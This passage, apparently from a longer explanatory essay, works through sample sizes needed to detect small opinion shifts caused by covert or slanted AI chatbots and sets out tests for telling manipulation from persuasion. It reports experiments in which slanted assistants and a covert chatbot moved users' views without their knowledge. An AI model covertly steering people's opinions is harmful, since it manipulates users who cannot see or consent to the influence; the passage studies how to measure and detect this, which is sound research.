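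n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the effect in SD. For *d* = 0.034, that is about 13,600 people per group.

An experiment needs fewer participants if researchers measure people's opinions at the start as well as the end. Much of the variation in final opinions comes from the opinions people already held, and researchers can subtract that part. If the earlier answers explain 79% of the variation, the experiment needs only 21% as many people as it would without them, or about 2,850 per group.

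| Effect to detect | People per group | If earlier answers explain 79% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (the single open conversation) | 120 | 25 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 330 |
| 0.034 SD (the covert chatbot) | 13,600 | 2,850 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 33,000 |

The 79% comes from the experiment itself. With 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the comparison group, the standard error (the typical random error in an estimate) would have been about 0.040 SD without earlier answers. The researchers had asked everyone about UBI several times beforehand, and using those answers reduced it to 0.018 SD.

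Even so, the experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. With the usual two-sided test, it had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. If another team repeated the experiment at the same size and found no effect, that would be only weak evidence against the original result.

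Low exposure also increases the number of participants a study needs. If the chatbot had reached everyone and moved them by 0.067 SD, about 3,500 people per group would have been enough to detect the effect without any earlier answers from them. If it had reached only half of them, the study would have needed roughly four times as many.

Large platforms could easily find 33,000 users for each group, but university researchers usually can't. Effects of 0.01 standard deviations will therefore probably go undetected unless platforms look for them or the law requires platforms to share their data.

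### Telling manipulation from persuasion

A large enough experiment can show that a system changed people, but a good argument and a trick can have effects of the same size. Researchers can try to distinguish the two in at least three ways.

To test whether an effect depends on secrecy, researchers can compare a slanted assistant with a balanced one and tell a random half of each group how their version works. If the slant moves people by 6 points without disclosure and 2 with it, 4 points depended on secrecy. Good evidence should remain mostly persuasive after disclosure. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, warning people that the chatbot would try to change their minds made little difference, whereas a banner about biased search results cut the effect of those results by almost half.

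Some manipulation also still works when it is disclosed. Warnings didn't reduce the effect of the slanted writing assistants, and Marianne knew exactly what her Twitter feed was doing to her. People may also reject sound advice once they hear who paid for it, so a smaller effect after disclosure doesn't prove that the advice was bad. The test also needs a large sample. Detecting a difference of 0.034 SD between the disclosed and undisclosed effects would take four groups of about 27,000 people each, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for participants' earlier answers.

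If people's beliefs about a subject become more accurate after they talk to a chatbot, it is more likely that the chatbot persuaded them than that it manipulated them. This test works well for questions with settled answers, but many interesting questions don't have one.

In a pilot study about social media, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla compared a slanted chatbot with a balanced one. People who got the slanted chatbot agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, by 0.19 SD at first and still by about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. The slanted chatbot may have moved some of them closer to the truth rather than giving them a false belief, since even the balanced chatbot's instructions described the research as mixed and the average effects as small.

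Questions about single facts also do not detect selective evidence. Suppose there are ten known findings about a new road, and a reader saw only the five in favour of it. That reader would answer correctly about each of the five. A better question is how many of the ten findings support the road.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that platforms could ask users whether they approve of a change in their thinking after it has happened. It would be best to ask after users have spent some time away from the system, and to show them their earlier answers, since few will remember what they thought months earlier.

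When asked whether a system changed them, some people will say yes even if it didn't, because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Asking a control group the same question gives a rough correction. If 30% of people who used a slanted assistant say it changed their mind for the better, and 20% of people who used one with no slant say the same, only the extra 10 points are evidence of the slant's effect.

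Telling people what they are endorsing is harder. A reader can see that their support for rent control rose from 50 to 56, but an experiment gives only the average effect on a group, so nobody can say how many of this reader's 6 points came from the feed. As with meta-preferences, the system may also have changed the standards by which the reader judges the change.

The viewers who slowly came to love quiz shows could pass all three tests. They would probably keep enjoying the programmes after learning why the service had recommended them, a taste for quiz shows can't be factually wrong, and many would say they were glad of the change. Better data wouldn't settle whether the service had manipulated them.
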